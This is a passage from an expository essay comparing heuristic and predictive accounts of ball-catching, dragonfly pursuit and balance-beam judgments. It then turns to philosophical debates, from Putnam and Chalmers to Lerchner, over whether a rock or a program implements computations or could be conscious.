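The other two theories use the *angle of gaze*, the angle *α* between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. If *y* is the ball's height above eye level and *x* is its horizontal distance from the fielder, then tan *α* = *y*/*x*, and so

*x* = *y* / tan *α*.

In Gigerenzer's heuristic, the fielder keeps *α* constant. The distance *x* then shrinks in proportion to the height *y*, and both reach zero together. This works well for a ball already coming down. But while the ball is still rising, *x* has to grow with *y*, so the fielder may have to back away from a ball that is going to land in front of them. McLeod and Dienes point out that this wastes time and ground.

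The physicist Seville Chapman suggested a better rule in 1968. The fielder lets the angle increase, but runs so that its tangent rises at a steady rate. When the ball comes back down to eye level, the tangent is still positive and finite. Since *y* is zero at that moment, *x* must be zero too, so the ball has reached the fielder. Psychologists call this *optical acceleration cancellation*, because the fielder keeps the tangent's rise from speeding up or slowing down.

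An example shows how a fielder can use this to choose which way to run. Suppose a ball leaves at 15 metres per second upwards and 15 metres per second forwards. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball lands after three seconds, 45 metres away. It is 10 metres up after one second and again after two. For a fielder standing at the landing point, the ball is 30 and then 15 metres away horizontally at those times, so the tangent is 0.33 and then 0.67. It has risen by the same amount in each second. For a fielder six metres too far back, the values are 0.28 and 0.48, so the rise is slowing down. For a fielder six metres too far forward, they are 0.42 and 1.11, so the rise is speeding up. The fielder should run forwards if the rise is slowing down and backwards if it is speeding up, and doesn't need to know how large the error is.

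Chapman considered only balls that follow a perfect parabola and fielders who run at a constant speed. McLeod and Dienes argue that neither restriction is necessary. The equation for *x* holds whatever path the ball takes, and any steady rate of rise works if the fielder can run fast enough to maintain it.

These theories predict different ways of running. Someone who knows the landing point can go straight there and wait. Someone who cancels optical acceleration arrives when the ball does, usually still moving, and runs more slowly if the ball stays up longer. Someone who keeps the angle constant from the start will sometimes set off in the wrong direction.

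### Fielders on film and in virtual reality

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer and a professional-level cricketer, as they ran forwards or backwards for balls from a machine. Each man faced about fifty balls, whose speed varied unpredictably. The men were still running when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. They accelerated all the way on long runs, but sped up and then slowed down on short ones. Despite these differences, the optical acceleration stayed close to zero. In samples totalling 42 successful catches, it differed reliably from zero in only three.

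In a second experiment, the researchers raised the launch angle from 45 to 64 degrees. The ball landed at about the same distance but took about four seconds to get there instead of three. A fielder who knew the landing point could have used the extra second to get into position. The man they filmed instead ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball. McLeod and Dienes conclude that fielders use a strategy that gets them to the right place without revealing where it is. They admit that a fielder might know the place and choose not to use that knowledge, though deliberately arriving at the last moment would be needlessly risky.

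The films do not show how fielders keep the optical acceleration near zero. Human vision is not very sensitive to acceleration, and a fielder might never register the tangent. Letting the angle of gaze rise more and more slowly as it gets steeper would have the same effect. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) describes another method, comparing how fast the tangent is rising now with how fast it was rising a moment ago. "Cancelling optical acceleration" therefore covers several possible procedures, though it is still much closer to a process model than Friedman's formulas are.

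Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, tested the theories by changing the vertical motion of virtual balls in mid-flight while participants ran to catch them. The participants were eight men and four women, all experienced players, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Someone who had predicted the landing point from the early flight should keep running towards it after the change, at least until they noticed that something was wrong. Someone cancelling optical acceleration should change speed as the tangent begins to rise faster or slower.

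The experiment also tested a third theory, the *linear optical trajectory*, in which fielders run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. This ties the ball's apparent upward motion to its apparent sideways motion, so a change in the vertical flight should also affect how fielders run sideways. The results fit optical acceleration cancellation but neither of its rivals. Warren said in a Brown University announcement (2010) that this contradicted the popular view that people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

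The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that fielders make one early prediction and stick to it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising their prediction, because a fielder who did that would also change speed when the ball did.

Other evidence is mixed. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) review research in which fielders keep to the strategy even for pop-ups, high balls that can depart dramatically from a parabola. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) reports an objection from Chodosh and colleagues, who argued that real fielders such as the baseball star Willie Mays look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. Fielders can also judge whether a ball is within reach, which the strategy does not cover. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017)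 concludes that these judgments are not based on cancelling optical acceleration. People may therefore know more about a ball's flight than they need to run to it.

### The same run from a planner

A run that fits the heuristic may also come from an agent that constantly predicts. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a fielder that contains a model of how balls fly. It estimates the ball's position and how uncertain that estimate is. At every step, it computes the series of movements that best balances the chance of a catch against effort and uncertainty, makes the first movement, takes in new information and plans again. The researchers based its top speed on Usain Bolt's sprints, made it slower when running backwards, and blurred its vision away from the centre of its gaze.

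They then gave the simulated fielder a catch like those in earlier experiments with people. The ball flew 15 metres in three seconds, and the fielder started about six metres from the landing point. The tangent of its gaze angle rose at a nearly constant rate. Its run also fitted the other main heuristics in the literature about as well as human runs had, although nobody had programmed any of them into it. When a ball's path is hard to predict, forecasting far ahead is little better than guessing, so the best plan is to keep watching the ball and adjusting.

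Under other conditions, the best plan relied on prediction. When the ball was going over its head and running backwards would have been too slow, the simulated fielder turned away, sprinted, and turned round again near the landing point. None of the heuristics fitted this run, even in the final moments when the fielder was watching the ball again. The best plan also relied on prediction when reactions were slow relative to the flight and the ball's path was reliable. An outfielder has about three seconds, so a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters. The catcher behind the batter often has only a fraction of a second, which is too little time to watch the ball before moving.

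Belousov and colleagues conclude that apparent rules of thumb are solutions to an optimal planning problem. This is true of their simulated fielder, but it does not follow that people plan. A simple feedback device could produce the same run by measuring the optical acceleration and speeding up or slowing down accordingly, without representing the ball's future path. Evolution or practice could have tuned such a device until it did about as well as a planner, just as Friedman's billiard player matches the formulas.

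Höfer and colleagues trained a simulated player by trial and error, giving it only camera input and a reward that depended on how well it caught. It learned to run in a way equivalent to Chapman's strategy. The training optimized its behaviour, but the player did not forecast the ball's flight.

The same researchers compared the two kinds of controller. One kind estimated the positions and speeds of the ball and the player and predicted the landing point. The other used only angles. Both caught the ball under ideal conditions. The predictive controllers did badly when their assumption about air resistance was wrong, but this hardly affected the angle-based ones. The angle-based controllers did badly when the researchers added a lot of random noise to the ball's flight, the player's vision and the player's movements. The predictive controllers did much better with this noise, and the planner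 designed by Belousov and colleagues was barely affected.

A planner also could not work from the angles alone. Höfer and colleagues show that two balls can appear at the same angle at the same moment and then follow different paths. A controller can steer by comparing the current angle with earlier readings, but a planner needs more than the current angle to predict the ball's path, so the two kinds of controller have to keep track of different things.

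This suggests a way to tell them apart in people. A system that predicts has to assume something about how balls behave, so if an experimenter makes that assumption false, the system should make a particular kind of mistake.

### Catching under the wrong gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, applied this idea to gravity. Eleven people chased virtual footballs that fell under normal gravity or under gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. A twelfth was excluded because their eye-tracking data were too noisy. The balls started 40 metres away and landed three metres from where the person had been standing. The researchers also varied the balls' size.

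They proposed that people continually estimate the remaining flight time from the ball's apparent size, the angle of gaze, how fast that angle is changing, and their prior knowledge of the ball's real size and the strength of gravity. In the formula, the remaining time is inversely proportional to gravity, so someone who assumes that gravity is weaker than it really is will overestimate the time left. The rule for cancelling optical acceleration does not include gravity, so it predicts a different pattern of paths.

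When gravity was stronger, people deviated further from the path of the ball, as the predictive model implies. A simulated fielder that cancelled optical acceleration did not reproduce this pattern, even when the researchers let its settings vary more to fit the data. The predictive model fitted best if people estimated gravity by giving a weight of about 0.19 to normal gravity and 0.81 to the gravity in the simulation. At 110 per cent of normal gravity, a person using these weights would assume about 108 per cent and overestimate the remaining flight time by nearly 2 per cent, or about 0.06 seconds at the start of a 3.5-second flight.

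This is the best recent evidence that people running to catch a ball use prediction, but the task may have encouraged them to predict. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to head for where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it had come back down to eye level. They never learned how well they had done. The analysis used only the paths they took before the ball vanished, but they already knew it would vanish. The virtual balls also met no air resistance, one of the main things that make real flights hard to predict.

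Aguado and López-Moliner point out that their model and optical acceleration cancellation predict almost the same runs under normal gravity. This, they say, is why Fink and colleagues could reach the opposite conclusion. They are also cautious about what their model implies. They lean towards the view that gravity limits what a fielder can work out from vision even though the brain need not represent gravity, since a combination of visual cues could indicate how strong it is. On that reading, people do estimate where and when the ball will land, but the model leaves open what steps they use.

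### Prediction in a hunting dragonfly

Researchers have studied more than the flight path in dragonflies, which catch other insects in the air. An old explanation is that dragonflies keep their prey in a constant direction as they close in. Sailors use the same principle to spot a collision course, because two ships that get closer on a constant bearing will collide. An insect could use this rule without predicting anything.

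Mischiati and colleagues (2015), in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*, tracked the head and body of hunting dragonflies separately. When a dragonfly turns its body, the image of the prey should sweep across its eyes, but the head turned the other way in time to cancel this movement. The head would have lagged behind if it had been responding to the moving image, so the timing suggests that the dragonfly's nervous system anticipates how its own turn will shift the image and corrects for the shift as it happens. When the prey moved unexpectedly, however, the dragonfly reacted only after seeing the change.

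The dragonfly's body turned to line up with the prey's flight path, which the constant-bearing rule alone would not explain. Mischiati and colleagues conclude that the dragonfly steers mostly by using internal models of its own body and of the prey's motion, and that it uses vision mainly to correct for unexpected changes.

The difference in timing is better evidence of prediction than the shape of a path, because the correction comes before the error could have had any effect. But this is only evidence of prediction over a very short time. A dragonfly could anticipate the effect of its next turn without working out where the whole chase will end. Whether that counts as having a model of its environment depends on what such a model requires. Either way, the dragonfly seems to combine prediction and reaction.

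### Will the beam tip?

People may combine rules and prediction in judgment too. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum, in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, studied how people judge whether a beam with blocks on both sides will tip left, tip right or stay balanced. The correct answer depends on the *torque* on each side, which is weight multiplied by distance from the pivot. In 1976, the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use a series of increasingly complex rules for this task, starting with the rule that the heavier side goes down.

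People may also run a *mental simulation*, imagining step by step how the beam moves under roughly correct physics. Because they see the blocks imprecisely, the simulation would sometimes give the wrong answer, especially when the two sides are nearly equal.

People who use a rule should make different mistakes from people who run a simulation. Suppose a balance beam has six blocks on the left and five on the right. If the left stack is four units from the pivot and the right stack is five units away, the torques are 24 and 25, and the beam tips slowly to the right. If the distances are one and six units, the torques are 6 and 30, and the right side drops at once. Someone who only compares weights will wrongly say "left" both times, while someone who simulates may well get the first beam wrong but should usually get the second right.

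Smith and colleagues showed 21 adults beams with small and large differences in torque. The adults were more accurate when the difference was larger, even between beams that the traditional rules treat alike. Earlier researchers had seen this effect in children. The effect remained when Smith and colleagues left out the most extreme beams, which is evidence against the explanation some of those researchers gave, that people switch to a visual shortcut when the difference is extreme.

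Simulation alone did not explain people's answers either. In three other experiments, with 98 participants in all, the researchers made the blocks irregular, used materials of different density, or changed the pivot. In the combination of strategies that best predicted the answers, people first check whether the beam looks symmetrical and, if it does, say that it will balance. Otherwise they usually go straight to simulation, but on about 36 per cent of judgments they first check whether one side is noticeably heavier and simulate only if neither is. On another 8 per cent, they guess.

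This model was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the participants, and it predicted well which beams they would find hard (*r* = 0.89). It also predicted the answers of 73 of the 98 people better than a model in which each person used a single traditional rule, and those of 85 better than simulation alone. Many of these differences were small. The mixture predicted answers clearly better than the rules for only 26 people, and clearly worse for five.

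The experiments are stronger evidence against rules alone than for simulation in particular. They show that people are sensitive to *how much* the sides differ, which a fixed comparison of weights would not explain. Simulation could explain it, but so could other processes. Artificial neural networks trained on balance problems also become more accurate as the difference in torque grows, and they need not simulate a beam falling.

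The mixture also depends on experience. In a final experiment, Smith and colleagues gave one group many beams for which "the heavier side goes down" was correct, and another group many for which it was wrong. People adjusted how much they relied on the rule to suit the beams they had come to expect. The same person might therefore apply the rule to a beam after seeing one set of examples, but run a simulation for the same beam after seeing another.

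## Does a rock carry out every procedure?

The psychologists who changed gravity in a virtual ball game assumed that people carry out one procedure and not another, and that a good enough test can reveal which. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof concluding that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, carries out every procedure of a certain basic kind. If the proof is sound, no test can show that a person carries out one such procedure and not another.

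Putnam was arguing against *functionalism*, the view that having a mind consists in having the right organization of inner states, whatever they are made of. Many functionalists think of this organization as a program. If a rock runs every program, and running the right one is enough to have a mind, then the rock has a mind. Putnam had helped to found functionalism, but he took this argument as a reason to give it up. The proof also matters to people with no theory of the mind, because there is little point in saying that a rabbit uses a heuristic if a rock uses the same one.

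### Putnam's seven minutes

The proof concerns *finite-state automata*, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. Putnam's example takes no input and has two states, A and B. Each state always leads to the other, so a run of seven states starting from A is ABABABA.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) restates the proof and gives the definition it relies on. A physical system *implements* an automaton, or carries it out, if we can pair the system's physical states with the automaton's states so that whenever one physical state causes another, the automaton's table leads from the first state's partner to the second's.

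Putnam's argument also requires a premise from physics that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice. Radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly reach the rock and leave it slightly different at every moment. Chalmers suspects that such influences might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the premise.

Now take the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Let *s*₁ stand for all the total states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ for those of the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. The seven collections do not overlap, because the rock never repeats a state. We can define a physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇", and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock is then in *a* for the first minute, in *b* for the second, and alternates between them until 12:07. If we pair *a* with A and *b* with B, the rock has run ABABABA.

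Putnam still has to show that *a* causes *b*. He imagines someone with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the state of the rock at one moment and everything that reaches it from outside. This person could use the laws of nature to work out that the rock would be in *b* a minute later. The proof works for any choice of automaton. With other groupings of its states, the rock that rolled down the hillside would have gone through the blindfolded hiker's routine of feeling, comparing and stepping.

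The rock did pass through certain states in a certain order, but the observer chooses which of them to join with "or". The states in *a* don't need to have anything in common except that someone who already knew the desired sequence grouped them. If we group all seven minutes together, the rock runs an automaton that stays in A for ever. If we separate the first minute from the other six, it runs one that moves to B and stays there. Kripke's sceptic uses a similar freedom to interpret past additions as "quus".

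For a longer calculation, whoever groups the rock's states has to do the calculation too. Suppose we want the rock to look for a divisor of 221 by trying one prime after another. We can't say which of its states counts as finding 13 until we have found 13 ourselves. For this reason, the forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* denies that the computation happens in the rock. This explains why nobody could use a rock as a computer, but it doesn't refute Putnam. His definition only requires that a suitable pairing exists, and mathematically, one exists even if nobody has constructed it.

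Chalmers changes the definition of implementation rather than excluding such groups of states as unnatural, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would justify excluding them.

### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion in less detail. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he suggests that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

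As Preston explains, Searle also has another argument, which he considers more fundamental. Alan Turing defined computation in terms of symbols such as 0 and 1, but someone who opens a computer finds voltages and no 0s or 1s. Searle concludes that *syntax*, the formal arrangement of symbols, is not a physical feature in the way mass is. He allows that a stricter definition of computation, with conditions about causes, might rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar. But he thinks this would not help, because even a laptop would still compute only in relation to people who treat its states as symbols.

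One can reject the claim that everything computes and still accept that nothing computes on its own. Chalmers replies mainly to the first claim.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues that implementation depends on what a system would have done under other conditions, as well as on what it did between 12:00 and 12:07. A requirement about states or inputs that did not occur is called a *counterfactual condition*. Putnam's rock fails to meet such conditions in two ways.

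The rock's transitions between states are unreliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a total state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam's imaginary mathematician could predict *b* only because Putnam also let them know what would reach the rock during the next minute. Chalmers thinks the mathematician shouldn't have this information, since the present state is supposed to bring about the next one.

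Putnam's mapping also leaves out part of the automaton's table. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other. A run that starts from A never reaches them, but without them it would be a different automaton. Putnam has paired no state of the rock with C, so there is no answer to what the rock would do in C. He has matched only a *trace*, the sequence of states in a single run. Chalmers's revised definition requires a corresponding physical state for every state of the automaton and a reliable causal transition for every entry in the table.

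Putnam had dismissed one kind of counterfactual condition because it depends on similarity between possible worlds, which he thought was hopelessly vague. Chalmers replies that his own conditions require that *b* follows whenever the system is in *a*, however it got there, which involves no comparison between worlds. A law of nature has the same form. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, their attraction would not be a law.

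Asking what a system would do if its input were different is also a good way to separate using a rule from merely fitting it. A toy could replay White's moves from a grandmaster's game. If Black happened to make the recorded replies, the toy would play as well as the grandmaster did. If Black made a different move, the toy would carry on with the recording, even if it lost its queen. The toy has no procedure for finding good moves, even though its moves in the first game fit one.

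### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that his own definition is still too weak. He considers a rock that contains a *clock* and a *dial*. A clock is any part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. Radioactive decay might provide one. A dial is any part that stays in whatever state someone sets it to, like a mark on the surface. Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain both.

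[3, 1] is the state in which the clock is at 3 and the dial is at 1. On the actual run, the dial is at 1. We pair [1, 1] with A, [2, 1] with B, [3, 1] with A, and so on. We also pair [1, 2] with C, [2, 2] with D, [3, 2] with C, and so on. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have run through C, D, C, D. Every entry in the table now has a physical counterpart, and the clock makes each transition reliable. Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out, so there is always a next state. A rock with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

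He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Without input, each state has exactly one successor, so the states can only form chains that end in loops. With input, a state can have several successors, and the input determines which one follows.

Most rocks do not implement automata with inputs and outputs, because they do not give the right outputs. Putnam accepted this and claimed only that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton. He thought functionalism would then collapse into *behaviourism*, the view that having a mental state is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. His claim would also defeat the purpose of the experiments on choice. The ball machine and the balance pick the same cities, so each would implement the other's procedure.

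Chalmers objects that Putnam has again matched only the inputs that actually occurred. Adding one more part, an *input memory*, overcomes this objection too. It records every input so far, as a notebook could. Each history of inputs then puts the system in a different state, and we can pair that state with the state the automaton would have reached after the same history.

Suppose two machines print 0 whatever number they receive, but one does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If we add a dial and an input memory to the simple machine, it implements the prime-tester. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

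The same trick works on the balance. Suppose that both machines receive all the cues at once and show their answer after ten seconds, and that the balance also has a dial and a notebook that records the cues and the time since they arrived. By this definition, the balance now uses take the best, although it still weighs every cue, doesn't stop at the first difference and never reads the notebook. Chalmers considers requiring that the states in the pairing affect what the system does, but he isn't sure this would work and prefers another solution.

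### Separate parts

So far, a single letter has stood for the state of the whole machine. Chalmers replaces it with a list that has one entry for each part, and calls the result a *combinatorial-state automaton*. Each entry must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. The table gives the next state of each part, which may depend on the other parts and on the input. The physical system must be one that would follow the table from every combination of states, including combinations that never occur.

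A small example shows how much this excludes. Suppose an automaton has two parts, X and Y, each either 0 or 1, which swap values at every step. We look for it in a rock, treating the left half as X and the right half as Y. We may choose which states of each half count as 0 and which count as 1. But the left half's next state has to count as 1 if the right half now counts as 1, and as 0 if the right half now counts as 0. If the two halves hardly affect each other, the left half will go into the same next state either way, and no choice of groupings can make that state count as both 0 and 1.

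The new definition also distinguishes the ball machine from the balance. The ball machine's parts are the levers and the ball, and the ball's next position depends on the lever it has reached, regardless of the later levers. The balance has no part that changes in this way. The notebook's record of elapsed time can't be such a part, because time passes at the same rate whether or not the first cues match.

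Chalmers admits that the account has gaps. If each part of a system recorded the complete state of all the parts at every step, the system would carry enough information for a pairing like Putnam's to work again. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Such a system is unlikely ever to exist, but Chalmers thinks that even an imaginary one ought not to count. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each entry in the table, but leaves the details for later.

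Requiring distinct regions may also be too strict, because real computers often store the same item of data in different places at different times. But some such requirement is necessary, because otherwise we could define the "parts" as arbitrary groupings of the whole system's states, and the stricter definition would be equivalent to the old one.

Chalmers replies to Searle that the wall almost certainly lacks the causal organization WordStar requires. He accepts that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense. Most systems implement more than one automaton, and every system implements the trivial automaton with a single state, so an observer can choose which automaton to talk about but not whether the system implements it. A rock therefore carries out some very simple procedures, but there is no reason to think that it carries out the hiker's.

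### Possibilities that never happen

The computer scientist Mark Bishop thinks that Chalmers's counterfactual conditions cannot serve the purpose Chalmers gives them. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) begins with a machine that Turing described. A wheel with three positions clicks round once a second unless a brake is on, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. The next position depends on the brake, so the machine's transition table branches. But if we know that the brake will stay off, we know that the wheel will run 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. A car's mileage counter, which goes through a series of different states, could match that run by Putnam's method.

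Bishop then imagines a robot that has a conscious experience of red while looking at a red square. Its program has many branches, most of which it does not use while looking at the square. An engineer deletes the unused branches one by one, until the robot can go through only the states it was already going through. If the final robot has no experience of red, then at some stage the experience faded because the engineer removed instructions that were not running. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if the first robot has the experience, so does the last one, and so does any physical system that we can match to the run. In his view, functionalism therefore implies that far too many things are conscious. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a related doubt in 1989, about whether blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could remove its experience.

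Bishop reports that Chalmers answered this argument by saying that the final robot no longer responds to input and acts like a clockwork toy. In reply, Bishop imagines that the original robot's camera fails, so the memory holding its picture always contains a red square. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

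But the broken camera is a poor parallel to the deletions, because the original robot's program would still respond if somebody changed the picture in its memory. Chalmers's 1996 paper makes a similar point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. Their visual cortex would still respond to stimulation, so we can draw the boundary of the system further in and find the branching there. The robot with the deleted branches would not respond no matter where we drew the boundary.

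That robot also differs from a rock. After the deletions, the machine's remaining parts may still drive one another, just as the levers would still direct the ball if only one pair of cities ever came up. To extend the argument to any object, Bishop has to rely on Putnam's groupings, which do not preserve any relation between parts.

Bishop's conclusion is only about conscious experience, where it has some appeal because it is hard to believe that what someone feels now depends on events that are not happening. The same thought is much less plausible for procedures. Someone who picks Milan because it is a regional capital is using take-the-best only if they would have gone on to another cue had Modena also been a capital. Similarly, a glass is fragile because of what would happen if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. An engineer who deletes the robot's branches removes its procedure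 piece by piece, whatever happens to its experience.

### Digits without meanings

Chalmers's conditions do not fully answer Searle's claim that a voltage is a symbol only because someone treats it as one. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answers it by denying that computation requires symbols with meanings. On his *mechanistic account*, certain mechanisms have the function of computing, as the heart has the function of pumping. A computing mechanism has parts that process *digits*, which are physical states that a given type of processor always treats the same way. A rock does not compute on this account, because none of its parts has the function of processing anything.

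In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst defends this account against an objection from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. An electronic gate with two inputs might output 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1, the gate computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts means 0, the same gate computes "or", because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Sprevak concludes from this that nothing is a definite computation until its states represent something.

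Dewhurst accepts that whether the gate counts as "and" or "or" depends on how someone labels the voltages, but he denies that the computation depends on the labels. The gate turns certain pairs of voltages into certain other voltages whatever anyone calls them, and he thinks this is enough to identify what it computes. He accepts the odd consequence that a chess computer and a machine that predicts share prices would be performing the same computation if they had the same internal structure. He also accepts that two calculators that always gave the same answers would be performing different computations if their internal structures differed.

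Preston's view is closer to Searle's: a device computes only because someone assigned its states to 0 and 1. The assignment is arbitrary in that a designer may choose either voltage for 1, although the designer can only use states that the device keeps apart. Nothing in physics, chemistry or biology seems to depend on being labelled first. Preston thinks that when scientists say a natural system computes, they are extending the concept because of useful similarities, not discovering the same activity that goes on in our machines.

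Which of them is right matters less for the question about heuristics than one might expect. Suppose we relabel the trays of the ball machine so that the left tray means "smaller". A machine that used to pick the larger city now picks the smaller one, but the ball still passes the levers in the same order and drops at the first one that tilts. Psychologists who ask whether people use take-the-best mostly want to know where people stop and what they ignore, and relabelling changes neither.

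The ball machine also suggests that a thing can have a procedure nobody assigned to it. If the machine had come together by accident, its levers would direct the ball the same way. Piccinini's account is stricter because it requires a function, and a machine formed by accident has none in the ordinary sense. Evolution might have given a rabbit's brain a function, though Searle would deny this, as he does for the heart.

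Some philosophers accept that computers compute but doubt that brains do. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, argues that when scientists map neural states onto a mathematical function, they specify the causal organization behind an ability such as detecting edges in a scene. The neural state mapped to the function's input causes the state mapped to its output. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Michael Kirchhoff objects that such functions are idealized. He compares them with the ideal gas law, which describes gases as if their molecules did not interact. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, he accepts computational models as a legitimate way to study the brain but thinks it is a mistake to claim that neural systems literally compute.

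Kirchhoff is right that a formula can fit the activity of nerve cells without describing how they produce it. Until there is further evidence, the formula is an as-if model. But researchers can look for that evidence by altering one part of the system and seeing what changes. A finding that one group of cells affects behaviour only when another group is silent, for example, would not depend on any idealized formula.

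### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) uses a new version of Searle's argument to argue that no program could be conscious just by running. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but does not present the paper as the company's view (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

Lerchner starts from the usual definition of implementation and asks where each of its elements is. The physical states are in the machine. The abstract states, he argues, are concepts, and only a being that has had experiences and worked out what they have in common can have concepts. A program that sorts pictures by colour may find a cluster of red ones, but without experience of red it has no concept of red. The pairing between physical states and concepts is also in the mind of such a being, which he calls the *mapmaker*. He avoids "observer" because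 it suggests someone who only looks on.

Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at 5 volts by itself, which he calls *discretization*. Counting that state and many slightly different ones as a 1 is *alphabetization*, which he thinks only a mapmaker can do. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the program because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages alike. Functionalists think that physical processes give rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. Lerchner thinks that physical processes give rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can anything count as a computation. If he is right, consciousness cannot be a product of computation, because computation already requires it.

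Lerchner uses a melody to argue against Piccinini. A device goes through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the rule used to interpret them, the voltages represent a tune, the same tune played backwards, or a list of share prices. Lerchner concludes that nothing in the device makes one of these the real computation.

The choice of key is less free than this suggests. Suppose the voltages are 2, 4, 2, 6 and the tune is C, D, C, E. Played backwards, the tune is E, C, D, C, so 2 volts would have to mean E at the first step and D at the third. To allow that, we would have to group the device's states by when they occur, as Putnam did with the rock. The example also covers only one run, which on Chalmers's account is not enough to identify a procedure. Lerchner is right that the same voltages could stand for notes or for prices, but only the labels differ, and Dewhurst already accepts that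 labels depend on us.

Alphabetization has a similar problem. In a working circuit, the next gate gives the same output for 2.0 and 2.1 volts, and would do so even if nobody had ever thought of either voltage as a symbol. An engineer built the gate to behave this way but does not have to keep interpreting it. Lerchner himself says that an organism does not choose how to divide up its surroundings; its metabolism filters them into discrete states, with nobody inside to read the result. If a metabolism can do this without an interpreter, it is unclear why a gate can't. Lerchner's answer is that the organism is a living subject with experiences. That may well affect whether the states mean anything to the system, but not whether the gate gives the same output for both voltages.

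Critics also object to the premise that every concept needs a being who already has experiences. This would mean that every computation needs one too, which someone who thinks the right computation could produce experience will not accept. Assuming the premise therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Some functionalists say that consciousness could emerge from a complex program as wetness emerges from water molecules. Lerchner replies that wetness comes from the physical properties of the molecules, whereas a program is only a description. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no sugar, but one that simulates a pocket calculator does give correct sums. The photosynthesis example therefore can't settle the disagreement, which is about whether consciousness is more like sugar or more like addition. The question is easier for procedures, because a computer that simulates someone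 using the take-the-best heuristic really does go through the cues in order.

Another objection is that neural networks work with continuous quantities rather than symbols. Lerchner replies that computers store these quantities as numbers from a finite set, and that even on an analogue chip, someone has to decide which charge counts as the result. Others think that a robot's cameras and arms would give its symbols meaning. Lerchner grants that they link the symbols to things in the world, but compares this to connecting a weather model to live instruments, which does not turn the model into weather.

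Lerchner's most useful distinction is between *vehicle causality* and *content causality*. A logic gate shows vehicle causality because it switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, and would do so even if the symbol meant nothing. In content causality, the meaning itself makes something happen. Lerchner thinks that digital machines have only vehicle causality and that consciousness requires more. Other researchers are less certain about consciousness in machines. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) finds confident claims on either side dubious. But a process model needs only vehicle causality, since a tilted lever knocks the ball into a tray whether or not the tilt means anything to the machine.

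In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop and a co-author largely agree with Lerchner but point out that Searle and others anticipated his claims. They also argue that tying computation to the brain's mechanisms does not remove the observer, because someone still has to decide what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to map it onto a computation. These choices are real. For example, if someone counts the operator who loads the balance as part of the machine, the larger system has a procedure that the balance alone does not. But once someone has settled what they are asking about, the answer no longer depends on that person.

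## Treating a thing as an agent: what the interpreter adds

A trapper can better predict what a rabbit will do by supposing that it is hungry, knows where the clover grows and hasn't noticed the net, without knowing anything about its nerve cells. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a thing really has beliefs if and only if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of its behaviour. The worry is that this makes belief depend on who is doing the predicting.

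### Three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out what the thing consists of and what is acting on it, and apply the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

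When we take the *intentional stance* toward a thing, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given where it is and what it could have noticed. Then we predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

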